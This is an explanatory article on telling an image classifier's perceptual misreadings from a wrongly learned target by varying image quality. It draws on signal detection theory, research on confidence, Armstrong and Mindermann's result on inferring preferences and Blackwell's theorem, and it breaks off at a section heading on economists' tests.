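# Varying image quality to tell a classifier's perceptual mistakes from a wrong learned target

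## What is the test, and what is it meant to tell apart?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "not cat". Most classifiers today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Their makers train them by running labelled pictures through the network and adjusting those numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. When a trained classifier gives a wrong answer, it may have misread the picture, or it may have read the picture correctly but learned to detect something other than what its makers intended. Misreading calls for a better camera or more varied training pictures, while a wrong target calls for different labels or for training pictures that rule that target out. A single wrong answer doesn't show which kind of mistake occurred. Varying the image quality is a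 way to tell them apart without examining the network's internal workings.

An informal version of the idea comes from an exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, from April 2025 or earlier. In *Mati_Roy's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, Mati_Roy wanted a clearer notion of "fundamental values" and of how to separate them from beliefs, for instance in a language model. As a simple case, Roy asked whether there is a meaningful way to say that a cat classifier values classifying cats, even though it sometimes fails.

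Another user answered with an example. A system outputs "no" for a picture of a cat, and the observer doesn't know whether it is a cat detector that misread the picture or a dog detector that correctly reported no dog. To find out, the observer shows it the same animal at higher resolution or from another angle. A cat detector probably won't repeat its mistake, so its answer should change to "yes", while a dog detector will likely still output "no". The commenter's reason was that "Beliefs react to such changes in evidence, while values don't."

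It helps to write out what each detector would answer to a picture of a cat, depending on what it takes the picture to show:

| The system takes the cat for | Cat detector answers | Dog detector answers |
|---|---|---|
| a cat | yes | no |
| a dog | no | yes |
| a fox | no | no |

Four of the six cells contain "no", so the first answer settles very little. In one of those cells, a dog detector has mistaken the cat for a fox, which combines both faults. But the two detectors give opposite answers in the top row, where the system reads the picture correctly, so the test uses a better picture to try to get the system into that row.

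### Why the labels leave the question open

The commenter's dog detector is a stark example of how training on pictures of cats can produce the wrong detector. This can happen because the labels leave much of what the network learns undetermined. A picture reaches the network as a grid of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side, a common input size, comes to 150,528 of them. Training compares the network's answer with the label for each training picture and adjusts the network towards agreement. Nothing in the procedure refers to cats as such. It constrains the answers on the training pictures, though a few mismatches usually remain even there. For every other picture, the answer depends on whatever general rule the network has learned.

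Many rules can fit the same labels. Suppose the training set consists of cats and dogs, with "yes" for each cat and "no" for each dog. The rules "cat" and "not a dog" both fit perfectly. They give different answers only for things like foxes and chairs, which the training set doesn't contain. Backgrounds are a more realistic source of this ambiguity. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms By Obstructing Classifiers* notes that models may use the colour or texture of the background to classify the object, and cites Beery and colleagues' example of a cow classifier. If nearly every cow in the training set stands on grass, a rule about grass will score nearly as well as a rule about cows.

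People disagree about how worrying this is. In the discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, a LessWrong post, one participant described a general way to construct counterexamples, which is to find two situations where the labelled examples are identical but the correct answer to some new case differs. Someone with only the labelled examples can't tell which situation they are in. The reply was that this argument proves too much, because it would make all statistical learning impossible. A person who labels cats and dogs could always "really" be asking about something else, yet in practice classifiers do learn cats and dogs. People also manage to teach each other concepts, and can see when the other person has understood.

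The reply seems right as far as it goes, since learning from examples plainly works much of the time. But it leaves open a narrower problem, which the test is meant to address. A network may have learned a rule that agrees with the intended one on nearly all ordinary pictures but differs from it on some unusual group of them.

### Targets, errors and disputed images

The intended target is the distinction that the makers wanted the classifier to learn, here cat or not cat. The learned target is the distinction that its answers would follow if it read every image perfectly. A little notation keeps these apart from the reading itself. Let $s$ be what a picture $x$ actually shows, and let $r(x)$ be what the classifier takes it to show. Let $I$ and $L$ be the intended and the learned target, each of them a rule that turns the contents of a picture into a label. Then

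- the right answer is $I(s)$, and
- the classifier's answer is $L(r(x))$.

These can differ because $r(x)$ is not $s$, because $L$ is not $I$, or for both reasons. A perceptual error is a wrong answer caused by misreading alone, with $L$ equal to $I$. Misreading a picture doesn't always cause a wrong answer. For example, a cat detector that mistakes a Siamese for a tabby still correctly answers "yes".

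An image is disputed if the intended target and the learned target assign it different labels, that is, if $I(s) \neq L(s)$. Which images are disputed depends on the two targets. If one is a cat detector and the other a dog detector, every picture of a lone cat is disputed, so any such picture works in the commenter's example. A picture of a chair would be useless, because both detectors label it "no" however sharp it is.

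Choosing pictures is harder for the wrong targets that real training is likely to leave behind. A network that responded to dogs would have failed on its cat labels, and its makers would have noticed. The wrong targets that go unnoticed are near misses like "not a dog", which agree with the labels on almost all the training pictures. To detect that one, an observer needs a picture of something like a fox or a chair. Sharper photographs of cats would all get a "yes", and the observer would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the right target. So the test requires either some prior idea of what the wrong target might be or a wide enough range of pictures to include, by luck, one on which the wrong target and the intended one disagree.

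### Ways to make an image better or worse

Evidence quality is how much information an image contains about the object in it. It depends on the question being asked. A blurred photograph may be enough to tell a cat from a chair but not from a fox. Experimenters can vary evidence quality in several ways.

- Resolution is the number of pixels that cover the object. Shrinking a picture from 224 pixels on a side to 28 leaves one pixel for every 64. Enlarging it again in software doesn't undo the damage, since the new pixels are guesses and carry no further information about this particular animal.
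- Noise is a random change to the value of each pixel, like the grain in a photograph from a dark room. The experimenter sets its strength and can draw fresh noise any number of times, which gives many versions of one picture at the same quality.
- Occlusion hides part of the object, behind a grey square or a fence, say. The loss depends on which part disappears as well as on how much. Covering a cat's face will usually do more harm than covering the same area of its flank.
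- Viewpoint is the direction from which the camera sees the object. A curled-up cat seen from behind could be any of several small furry animals, and a picture from the front supplies evidence of another kind. It often supplies a new background and new lighting too, so a changed answer may have little to do with the cat.
- Viewing time is how long an observer has to look. With human observers, experimenters flash a picture for a fraction of a second and often follow it with a meaningless pattern, to cut further visual processing short. Many networks process each picture in a single pass of fixed length, so for them viewing time has no direct counterpart.

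Really improving a picture's quality means photographing the animal again with a better camera, whereas lowering it takes only a line or two of code. An experimenter can therefore run the test in reverse, starting with good pictures and degrading them in steps. Some errors are already present in the best pictures, and others appear only as the pictures get worse.

### What "wanting" and "believing" amount to

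The commenter speaks of what a classifier wants and believes, but the test needs far less than those words suggest. The "belief" can be $r(x)$, whatever in the system's processing varies with the evidence about what the picture shows. The "value" can be $L$, the rule that stays fixed while the evidence changes. Neither requires experiences, plans or a stake in the outcome. Some people reserve "wanting" for programs that search through possible actions for one that scores well. An ordinary classifier doesn't want anything in that sense, because it just applies a fixed rule to its input, but the test works the same way under either usage.

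The network also doesn't need separate components for reading and deciding. When a weight is attached to a spring, the same force that reflects how far the weight is from its resting point also pushes it back, so the spring has no separate parts for "belief" and "value". A network's processing may be just as mixed. In that case, $L$ and $r$ are a way of describing its answers, and the description is useful if some wrong answers go away when the pictures improve and others do not.

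Before proposing the test, the commenter conceded that if a system is given to want to say "cat" exactly when it believes there is a cat, no test can separate its wanting from its believing. In the notation above, an observer who assumes this has set $L$ equal to $I$. Every wrong answer is then a perceptual error by definition, and there is nothing left to find out about the target. The test is useful only when the observer treats the learned target as unknown.

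Mati_Roy suggested that the concession holds for every system that an observer can study only through its behaviour, and cited a theorem to that effect about irrational agents. Roy wrote that, seen from outside, the cat classifier could be a human mind that wants a flourishing life but is so badly mistaken about how to get one that it only says "cat" when it sees cats. This is a much stronger claim than the commenter's, which concerned a system whose target the observer already knows. Roy still liked the test, and grouped it with attempts to improve a system's decision-making until it makes no mistakes, so that its behaviour would show its values directly. The other approaches Roy listed were to look inside the system, to assume in advance what kinds of reasoning error it makes, and to ask it about its values.

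The commenter also said that the test assumes mistakes are "random and somewhat unlikely", and so will probably disappear when the evidence is better or of a different kind. The test becomes weaker as mistakes become more common. Suppose, for illustration, that a cat detector misreads 5% of clear cat pictures, regardless of how it did on earlier pictures of the same cat, and that a dog detector outputs "no" for 99% of them. A "no" to the second, clear picture is then about twenty times as probable from the dog detector as from the cat detector, which is strong evidence. If the cat detector misread half of all clear cat pictures, the ratio would drop to about two, and the observer would need many more pictures of the animal to reach the same confidence.

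More pictures help only if the mistakes are random. Roy also made this point, though tentatively, saying that noisy errors would cancel out while correlated errors would remain. A cat detector might misread every hairless cat, perhaps because its training set had none. Another photograph of the same hairless cat, however sharp, would get the same "no", and the observer would mistake a perceptual error for a wrong target. Someone else might argue from the same answers that the learned target really was "furry cat".

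## How should errors change with better evidence under each explanation?

A few photographs of one hairless cat can't show which explanation is right, so the test needs many pictures at several levels of quality. The model below uses signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions based on noisy information, to predict how often each kind of classifier should go wrong at each level. It is an illustration made for this text, with round numbers, and has not been fitted to a real classifier.

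### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection theory, an observer (a person or a network) reduces each picture to a single number, the internal response. A high number favours "cat" and a low one favours "not cat". Noise in the picture or the observer makes the number vary, so pictures of cats produce a spread of responses, as do pictures of other things. In the model, each spread is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

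Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of that noise. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the pictures carry no usable information, while at d′ = 4 the curves barely overlap. The criterion is the level of response above which the observer answers "yes".

Let the cat curve have its centre at +d′/2, the other curve at −d′/2, and put the criterion at 0, halfway between them. Half of the pictures show cats. An observer with the right target then errs whenever noise carries the response across the criterion, which happens with probability

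$$p = \Phi(-d'/2),$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

An experimenter can't see the internal responses, but can recover d′ from the answers. If H is the share of cats that get a "yes" (the hit rate) and F is the share of other things that get a "yes" (the false alarm rate), then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F).$$

Hits of 84% and false alarms of 16% give a d′ of 2. Suppose the observer becomes more reluctant to say "yes", perhaps because cats are rare or false alarms are harmful, and its criterion moves up by one unit. Hits drop to 50% and false alarms to 2%, but d′ is still 2. The observer distinguishes cats from other things as well as before, yet it misses three times as many cats. An experimenter who showed it only cats might conclude that its target had changed, so the test needs pictures from both classes.

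The theory doesn't predict how much d′ will rise when somebody doubles the resolution or halves the noise. Green, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this point about tilted patterns. You can't infer d′ for a two-degree tilt from d′ for a one-degree tilt, because the relationship could be linear, logarithmic or exponential. The experimenter therefore has to measure d′ at each level of quality.

### What a wrong target adds

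Suppose next that the learned target differs from the intended one on a share δ of the pictures. On these disputed images, the internal response has its centre on the wrong side of the criterion. The observer gives the wrong answer when it reads the picture correctly, with probability 1 − p, and gives the right answer only when it misreads. Its total error is therefore

$$(1-\delta)\,p + \delta\,(1-p).$$

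With one picture in ten disputed and d′ = 2, the undisputed pictures contribute 0.9 × 16%, or about 14 points of error, and the disputed ones contribute 0.1 × 84%, or about 8, which makes 23% in all. The other levels follow in the same way:

| Error rate | d′ = 0 | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right target, all images | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| Wrong target, all images | 50% | 35% | 23% | 12% |
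| Wrong target, disputed images only | 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% |

As image quality improves, the error rate falls towards zero if the observer learned the right target, but levels off at 10%, the share of disputed images, if it learned the wrong one. With the wrong target, the share of errors that fall on disputed images also rises, from only a tenth at d′ = 0, where the observer is guessing about everything, to 83% at d′ = 4. Mistakes on the clearest pictures are therefore the best place to start looking for disputed images.

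The last row is the most distinctive because its error rate rises as the evidence improves. A dog detector that sees only a grey smear will say "yes" to some cats by accident, but it stops doing so when the picture is sharp. Total error can hide this pattern. If 1% of images were disputed instead of 10%, total error at d′ = 4 would be 3.2%, against 2.3% for the right target. That gap could easily go undetected in a modest test set, although the error rate on the disputed images would still be 98%.

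A wrong target also distorts the measurement of d′. Suppose the true d′ is 4 and the disputed images are spread evenly over both classes. Scoring the answers against the intended labels would give a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, which the formula converts to a d′ of about 2.4. Clearer images could not raise this estimate above 2.6. Experimenters should therefore estimate sensitivity from examples on which every plausible wrong target agrees with the intended one.

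The model assumes that an undisputed picture always moves the response towards the right side and that only noise moves it away. The hairless cat breaks this assumption, because a sharper photograph shows more bare skin and may push the response further in the wrong direction. The error rate on that cat would then rise with image quality, just as it does on a disputed image. A rising curve therefore shows only that the picture's average response lies on the wrong side of the criterion.

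### Why a floor proves little

A floor is the easiest of these effects to notice and the weakest as evidence. Human observers blink, daydream and press the wrong key, so they make a few errors even on pictures that anyone could identify. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, call these errors lapses. Their subject is the psychometric function, the curve that relates an observer's performance to the strength of the stimulus, and they write it as

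$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(x).$$

Here x is the strength of the stimulus, F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the performance from guessing alone, which is 0.5 with two choices. The lapse rate λ is the error rate that remains however strong the stimulus is, so performance levels off at 1 − λ.

Ignoring lapses can badly distort the rest of the curve. In an example by Wichmann and Hill, an observer answers the first 49 trials at the strongest stimulus correctly, then blinks on the 50th and guesses wrong. This one trial cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the fit fixes the lapse rate at zero, but hardly changes it if the fit allows for a small lapse rate.

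Lapses can also produce exactly the same total error as a wrong target. The total error in the model rearranges to δ + (1 − 2δ)p. Suppose an observer has the right target but fails to look at a share 2δ of the pictures and guesses on those. Half of the guesses are wrong, which contributes δ, and the remaining pictures contribute (1 − 2δ)p. The two totals agree at every level of d′, so no amount of data on total error could tell the two explanations apart. For example, someone who guesses blindly on a fifth of the pictures would produce the same 50%, 35%, 23% and 12% as an observer with a tenth of them in dispute.

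In people, the size of the floor helps a little in identifying its cause. Wichmann and Hill restrict λ to at most 0.06 and say that a higher rate normally means that the experiment went wrong or that the observer needs to be encouraged, or possibly replaced. By that standard, lapses could explain a 3% floor in a careful human observer, but a 10% floor would need another explanation. A network doesn't have lapses of attention, but its errors can level off for other mundane reasons. The answer key may contain wrong labels, or some of the cats may be hidden behind objects, where higher resolution can't reveal them.

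Tracking errors on individual pictures can distinguish lapses from disputed images, because lapses occur at random across pictures. Suppose the experimenter makes ten versions of each picture at d′ = 4, each with fresh noise. An observer who lapses has a 12% chance of error on every version, so it would get eight or more of the ten wrong for only about one picture in 700,000. An observer with the wrong target would do so for 99.9% of the disputed images. This comparison assumes that fresh noise makes errors independent from one version to the next. Consistent errors on a picture would rule out lapses, but the hairless cat would also produce them.

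### Confidence in wrong answers

Confidence offers another possible clue. In the model, a simple measure of confidence is the distance between the internal response and the criterion. For a misreading, its average is

$$\frac{\varphi(d'/2)}{\Phi(-d'/2)} - \frac{d'}{2},$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This shrinks as d′ grows. When a picture is clear, its typical response lies far above the criterion, so noise seldom drags it below, and on the rare occasions when it does, the response usually ends up only just below. On disputed images the wrong answers come from correct readings, so confidence in them grows along with confidence in correct answers generally.

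| Mean distance from the criterion | d′ = 0 | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreadings of undisputed images | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Wrong answers on disputed images | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| All wrong answers, one image in ten disputed | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.76 |

An experimenter who doesn't know which images are in dispute sees only the bottom row. Average confidence in errors dips at first, while most errors are still ordinary misreadings, then rises steeply once most of those misreadings are gone.

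Psychologists call the pattern for undisputed images the "folded X". On a plot of confidence against how easy the task is, the lines for right and wrong answers start close together and spread apart, like an X folded in half. *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence* (Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs, 2016) reports the pattern in five people who heard a stream of clicks in each ear and judged which was faster, over 22,427 trials. As the difference between the streams grew, the listeners became more confident when right and less confident when wrong. Another 27 people showed the same pattern when they judged which of two countries had the larger population.

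Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs proved in a companion paper, *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence* (2016), that the pattern doesn't depend on bell curves. They define confidence as the probability that a choice is correct, given the choice and the internal response. Their proof assumes that low-confidence responses make up a growing share of the errors as evidence improves, and that a given response always translates into the same confidence, whatever the quality of the evidence. However, you can't tell from the pattern how an observer arrives at its confidence. Fleming and Daw simulated three different mechanisms in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017), and all three produced the pattern.

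The second assumption is a serious problem for a test that varies image quality, because an observer can often see how good the picture is. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, give the example of a driver who has to tell a red light from a green one in heavy rain. The driver may doubt the answer both because the colour looks ambiguous and because the rain is plainly obscuring the view. In their simulations, observers received a second signal about how hard each trial was. The folded X appeared when this signal was very noisy, but when it was reliable, confidence in both right and wrong answers rose as trials got easier, a pattern they call the "double increase". Observers were right to use the second signal, because it made confidence a better guide to accuracy.

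The same thing happens in the cat model. An observer who knows d′ for each picture can convert a response into the odds of being correct, and the logarithm of those odds is d′ times the response's distance from the criterion. For misreadings, the average log odds rise from 0 to 0.64, 1.05 and 1.49 as the evidence improves. So confidence that grows with better evidence doesn't by itself point to a wrong target.

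The size of the confidence values still distinguishes the two kinds of error. On disputed images, the corresponding averages are 0, 1.01, 2.58 and 8.22. With either way of computing confidence, the classifier's average confidence in a wrong answer on a disputed image is as high as in a correct answer on an ordinary image of the same quality, while its average confidence in a misreading is lower. It is therefore safer to compare wrong answers with right ones at the same quality level than to track how confidence in errors changes across levels.

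### People and networks on the same task

In *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern* (2026), Xue, Fung and Rahnev tested which pattern people show when image quality changes. Participants saw a patch of blurred stripes for a tenth of a second, judged whether it leaned left or right of 45 degrees, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The experimenters varied the task's difficulty in two ways. They changed the contrast of the stripes, which affects how well people can see them, and separately changed the tilt from 45 degrees, which affects the distance from the boundary between the two answers but not how clear the patch is. Each person did 900 trials, with three levels of contrast and three of tilt in mixed order. A second experiment replaced the stripes with moving dots and varied how many of them moved together. The team recruited 78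 people and excluded six who performed near chance.

They also trained 30 small networks on about 14,000 images of striped patches. The networks shared one four-layer design and differed only in their random starting values. Each network output a single number whose sign gave the answer. The researchers used the number's distance from zero as the network's confidence, as in the first version of the cat model.

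Both changes made the task easier for people and for networks. Confidence in correct answers rose in every case. The average slopes for wrong answers were as follows, with the people's ratings and the networks' outputs on different scales:

| Confidence in wrong answers | As visibility improves | As distance from the boundary grows |
|---|---|---|
| People, striped patches | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| People, moving dots | +0.16 | −0.05 |
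| Networks, striped patches | −0.037 | −0.10 |

People became more confident in their mistakes when they could see better, and less confident when the tilt grew. Only 17 people in the final sample judged the dots, and both slopes for errors there fell just short of statistical significance. The networks showed the folded X for both changes, and 29 of the 30 had a negative slope for contrast.

Resolution, noise and viewing time belong with contrast because they change how well an observer can see an object without changing the object itself. Fung, Shekhar and colleagues support this grouping in *Similarities and differences in the effects of different stimulus manipulations* (2025). In two online experiments with 62 people, they varied the size, duration, noise, stripe width and tilt of similar patches, and only tilt produced a folded X. Duration was a poor test, though, because increasing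 it from 33 to 500 milliseconds hardly changed accuracy or confidence. On this evidence, falling confidence is a poor sign of perceptual mistakes in people, at least when they can see how good the image is.

The result for networks is more encouraging, but narrow. The networks were tiny, chose between two possible answers, and were trained on images at all three levels of contrast. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a large classifier or an unfamiliar distortion. The slope for contrast was also much shallower than the slope for tilt. Training pushes a network's output towards the true odds of being correct, so it could lead a network that can register contrast to scale its output accordingly, as people seem to. A larger network might do this more and no longer show the pattern.

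### Exceptions

The division between visibility and distance from the boundary doesn't always hold, even for people. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) showed 60 people handwritten digits from 1 to 8 under lighter or heavier noise. Noise affects visibility, so confidence in errors should have been higher on the clearer digits. It was slightly lower, at 2.68 against 2.74 on a four-point scale, while confidence in correct answers rose from 3.39 to 3.66. The drop in confidence on errors is small and only just significant (p = 0.041), so it is weak evidence of a real decrease, but the results clearly don't show a double increase.

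Xue and colleagues discuss another exception, an earlier experiment by Shekhar and Rahnev in which the striped patches were shown in pixel noise that kept overall contrast the same on every trial. The folded X reappeared, perhaps because people couldn't tell at a glance which trials were easier. This explanation fits the rain example but is incomplete. When Xue and colleagues re-examined older data in which people had explicit information about difficulty, the folded X disappeared but didn't clearly become a double increase.

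Confidence in errors can also rise for a reason closer to the wrong-target case. Rausch and Zehetleitner note that the decline disappears when the stimulus makes an answer probable without guaranteeing it. An observer can then read a clear stimulus correctly, give the more probable answer and still be marked wrong. Something similar may happen with general knowledge. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026) compared people with GPT-4, now an old language model, on 60 questions. People's confidence in their wrong answers rose again on the easiest quarter, perhaps because the few people who miss an easy question firmly hold a false belief that more evidence of the same kind wouldn't change.

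### A protocol

An experiment built on all this would track each object separately and treat the totals as a by-product.

1. Choose objects from both classes and photograph each as clearly as possible. Include plain examples and also likely disputed images, such as foxes if the suspected target is "not a dog".
2. Make four or five quality levels of each picture, from nearly useless to excellent. The website of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting psychometric functions, warns that data contain almost no information about the lapse rate unless they include enough trials where performance is close to its ceiling, so the excellent level needs plenty of pictures.
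3. At each level, make about ten versions of every object with independent noise, or take ten views. Showing the identical file again is pointless with a network that always returns the same answer to the same input. Two versions are too few. At d′ = 2, an observer with the right target and no lapses would get both wrong for about 25 objects in every 1,000 by chance.
4. With human observers, mix the levels in random order. Hangya and colleagues point out that people can learn the difficulty of a whole block of similar trials and adjust their confidence to it. Mixing doesn't stop them from seeing the quality of each picture, as the striped patches showed.
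5. Record the answer and the confidence for every version. For a network with more than two labels, the gap between its two highest outputs before conversion to probabilities is a reasonable measure. Among seven measures that Shekhar and colleagues tried in a network model of the digit task, this one matched people's ratings best.
6. Estimate d′ at each level from the plain examples, using hits and false alarms, and check that it really rises. If it doesn't, the supposed improvement hasn't given the observer better evidence.
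7. Plot the error rate of each object against d′. Ordinary misreadings fall towards zero, and lapses leave a low floor under every object alike. Pick out the objects whose errors stay high or climb, and compare the confidence of those errors with that of correct answers at the same level.
8. Test the selected objects again with new noise and new photographs, because a search through thousands of objects will turn up some that did badly by luck. For those that fail again, photograph others that share the suspicious feature, such as more hairless cats, and see whether the errors follow it.

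## Can answers alone reveal what a classifier is aiming at?

The protocol produces a list of objects that the classifier keeps getting wrong, however clear the picture is. As with the hairless cat, either a wrong target or a consistent misreading could explain those errors. A sceptic can claim that even the correct answers come from a wrong target combined with misreadings that happen to offset it. There is a proof that the answers alone can't refute any of these explanations.

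### Every target fits every set of answers

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether you can work out what people want from what they do. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. The behaviour is a policy π, which specifies an action for every situation. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

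Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function.

For classifiers, the result doesn't depend on a planner that ignores the reward function, which may look like a cheat. A classifier's answer to a picture x is L(r(x)), its target L applied to its reading r(x). Any L that assigns "yes" to some things and "no" to others can reproduce every answer the classifier gave, provided that each r(x) is something to which L assigns the answer given for x. For example, a classifier that answers "yes" to every cat and "no" to everything else could be a dog detector that takes every cat for a dog and everything else, dogs included, for a chair.

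Armstrong and Mindermann single out three trivial explanations that fit any behaviour at all. Applied to a cat classifier, they are:

- The classifier is indifferent between answers and outputs these ones regardless. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always produces π.
- The classifier wants exactly the answers it gives. The reward is 1 for the answer it gave and 0 for the other, and the planner picks the answer with the highest reward.
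- The classifier wants to avoid exactly the answers it gives. The rewards have the opposite sign, and the planner picks the worst answer every time.

Preferring simple explanations, the usual scientific way to rule out silly ones, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so a program that generates any explanation needs only a little more code to generate the behaviour. No explanation's program can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The three trivial explanations add only a few lines to that program, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the sign of the rewards and having the planner reverse it back also turns the sensible explanation into an opposite one of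 nearly the same length. For example, "it tries to label cats correctly" becomes "it tries to label cats wrongly and is very bad at it".

They also argue, without proof, that a sensible explanation of a human is much longer than the trivial ones, because it has to record in detail how each bias works. This is less convincing for a cat classifier, whose sensible explanation could be quite short. But the rest of the argument applies to any behaviour, so the sensible explanation can't be much shorter than the trivial ones. "About as short" also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but choosing that language would amount to assuming the answer.

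### What varying the quality adds

The theorem still applies even if we vary the image quality, which gives us many more answers than a single set of pictures. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person studying the agent can already predict its action in every possible situation. A sharp picture and a blurred picture of the same cat are two of those situations, so the answers at all quality levels together make up one policy.

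If a detector answers "yes" to 50% of cats in the worst pictures and 98% in the best, someone could describe it as a dog detector that mistakes more cats for dogs as the pictures improve. This description fits every answer. Rejecting it requires an assumption about how the classifier processes pictures, namely that a better view shouldn't make cats look more like dogs. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and point out that people must share some of them, because otherwise they wouldn't agree so often about what somebody else wants and where that person is being irrational.

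The test needs two such assumptions. One is that misreadings become rarer as the evidence improves, which rules out the dog detector. The other is that image quality affects how well the classifier reads a picture but not the answer it is aiming at. Economists call this an exclusion assumption. Without it, the second trivial explanation remains possible, because the classifier's target could be "cat, unless the picture is blurred". This target is less far-fetched than the dog detector, because a network might learn something like it if most of the blurred pictures in its training set showed dogs.

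### When better evidence has to help

The assumption that misreadings shrink has some support from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. Let z be a clear picture, y a degraded one, and s the thing that both show. Statisticians call y a garbling of z if someone could produce it from z by a procedure that doesn't depend on s:

$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_z G(y \mid z)\,P(z \mid s).$$

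Here G is the degrading procedure. Blackwell's theorem says that z is at least as valuable as y for every decision, whatever the utilities and prior beliefs, if and only if y is a garbling of z. The "if" half holds because anyone with the clear picture could degrade it and answer as they would have answered the degraded one, so having the clear picture can't leave them worse off. It follows, as Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) state, that more accurate information in Blackwell's sense gives a Bayesian decision maker higher expected utility. A Bayesian decision maker updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the best action.

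Shrinking a picture and adding noise to it are both garblings. Adding noise counts even if experimenters draw fresh noise for each version, because bell-curve noise with a variance of 4 has the same distribution as noise with a variance of 1 plus independent noise with a variance of 3. Covering more of the animal is a garbling only if the larger patch includes the smaller one. Changing the viewpoint usually isn't a garbling, since nobody could compute a cat's face from a picture of its back, or the reverse. A frontal view is probably better evidence, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

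Even for a true garbling, the guarantee covers only the average over all pictures, so answers on an individual picture, such as the hairless cat's, can still get worse as quality improves. It also applies only to an observer that makes the best possible use of the images at each quality level. A network may fall well short of that, and sharper images sometimes make its answers worse. The assumption is therefore safest when the classifier has had plenty of training at every quality level in the test.

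### Costs and base rates can look like bad eyesight

An observer that does make the best possible use of the evidence can still produce misleading patterns of error. The cat model put the criterion, the level of response above which the observer answers "yes", halfway between the two classes. That is the best place for it only if cats and other things are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In general, the best criterion is

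$$c = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}, \qquad \beta = \frac{P(\text{not cat})}{P(\text{cat})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

This follows from Bayes' rule. An internal response of x multiplies the odds that the picture shows a cat by $e^{d'x}$, and "yes" is the better answer once $d'x$ is greater than ln β.

Unequal costs are common in practice. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, give the example of pneumonia, where a false diagnosis is an inconvenience but a missed case can kill. Suppose that half of the pictures show cats and that missing a cat is four times as bad as a false alarm. Then β is 1/4, and the best possible observer behaves as follows:

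| | d′ = 0 | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | always "yes" | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.35 |
| False alarms | 100% | 81% | 38% | 5% |
| Misses | 0% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

At d′ = 1, this observer answers "yes" to 81% of the things that aren't cats, compared with 31% if its criterion were in the middle. Its hit rate is 97%, which still gives a d′ of 1, so the extra false alarms come from a bias toward "yes" rather than worse perception. But false alarms fade as the evidence improves, just as ordinary misreadings do. An experimenter might therefore buy a better camera to get rid of them, when changing the relative penalties for misses and false alarms would have removed most of them immediately.

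The misses are harder to interpret. They rise as the pictures improve, from nothing at d′ = 0 to almost 5% near d′ = 1.7, before falling. A rising error rate was the most distinctive sign of a disputed image, but this observer has the right target. Its misses rise because it calls everything a cat when the pictures are useless, then starts answering "no" as they improve, and some of those first "no"s are wrong. The size of the error rate helps to distinguish the two cases, since 5% is far below the 69% to 98% on disputed images. Testing with better pictures also helps, because this observer's misses eventually fall.

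A second observer thinks both mistakes are equally bad but believes that cats are four times as common as everything else combined. Its β is also 1/4, so its criterion matches the first observer's at every d′, and the two give the same answer to every picture. The first observer differs from a neutral one in its values and the second in its beliefs, but we could not tell them apart by their answers, however many pictures we showed them under these conditions.

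Changing the conditions tells the two observers apart. If the experimenter convinces both that half of the pictures show cats, the second observer's criterion moves to 0 and its false alarm rate at d′ = 1 drops from 81% to 31%. The first observer's answers don't change, because it already believed this. If the experimenter instead penalizes both kinds of mistake equally, only the first observer's criterion moves.

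You can't do either of these things to an ordinary trained network, because training has already fixed its criterion. Its makers would have to retrain it, and the tool they would normally use doesn't distinguish costs from base rates. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, note that engineers use class weights for both purposes. A class weight multiplies the penalty for mistakes on one class, and engineers apply it when that class is rare or when they care more about getting it right. If the true chance that a picture shows a cat is p, a weight of 4 on cats under the usual logarithmic penalty moves the best output to

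$$\frac{4p}{4p + (1-p)},$$

which is also the right probability in a world where cats are four times as common relative to other things. A picture with a 20% chance of being a cat gets an output of 50%. Anyone who compares the network's confidence in right and wrong answers therefore needs to know the weights, since they can make a doubtful "yes" look like a firm one.

### The economists' tests

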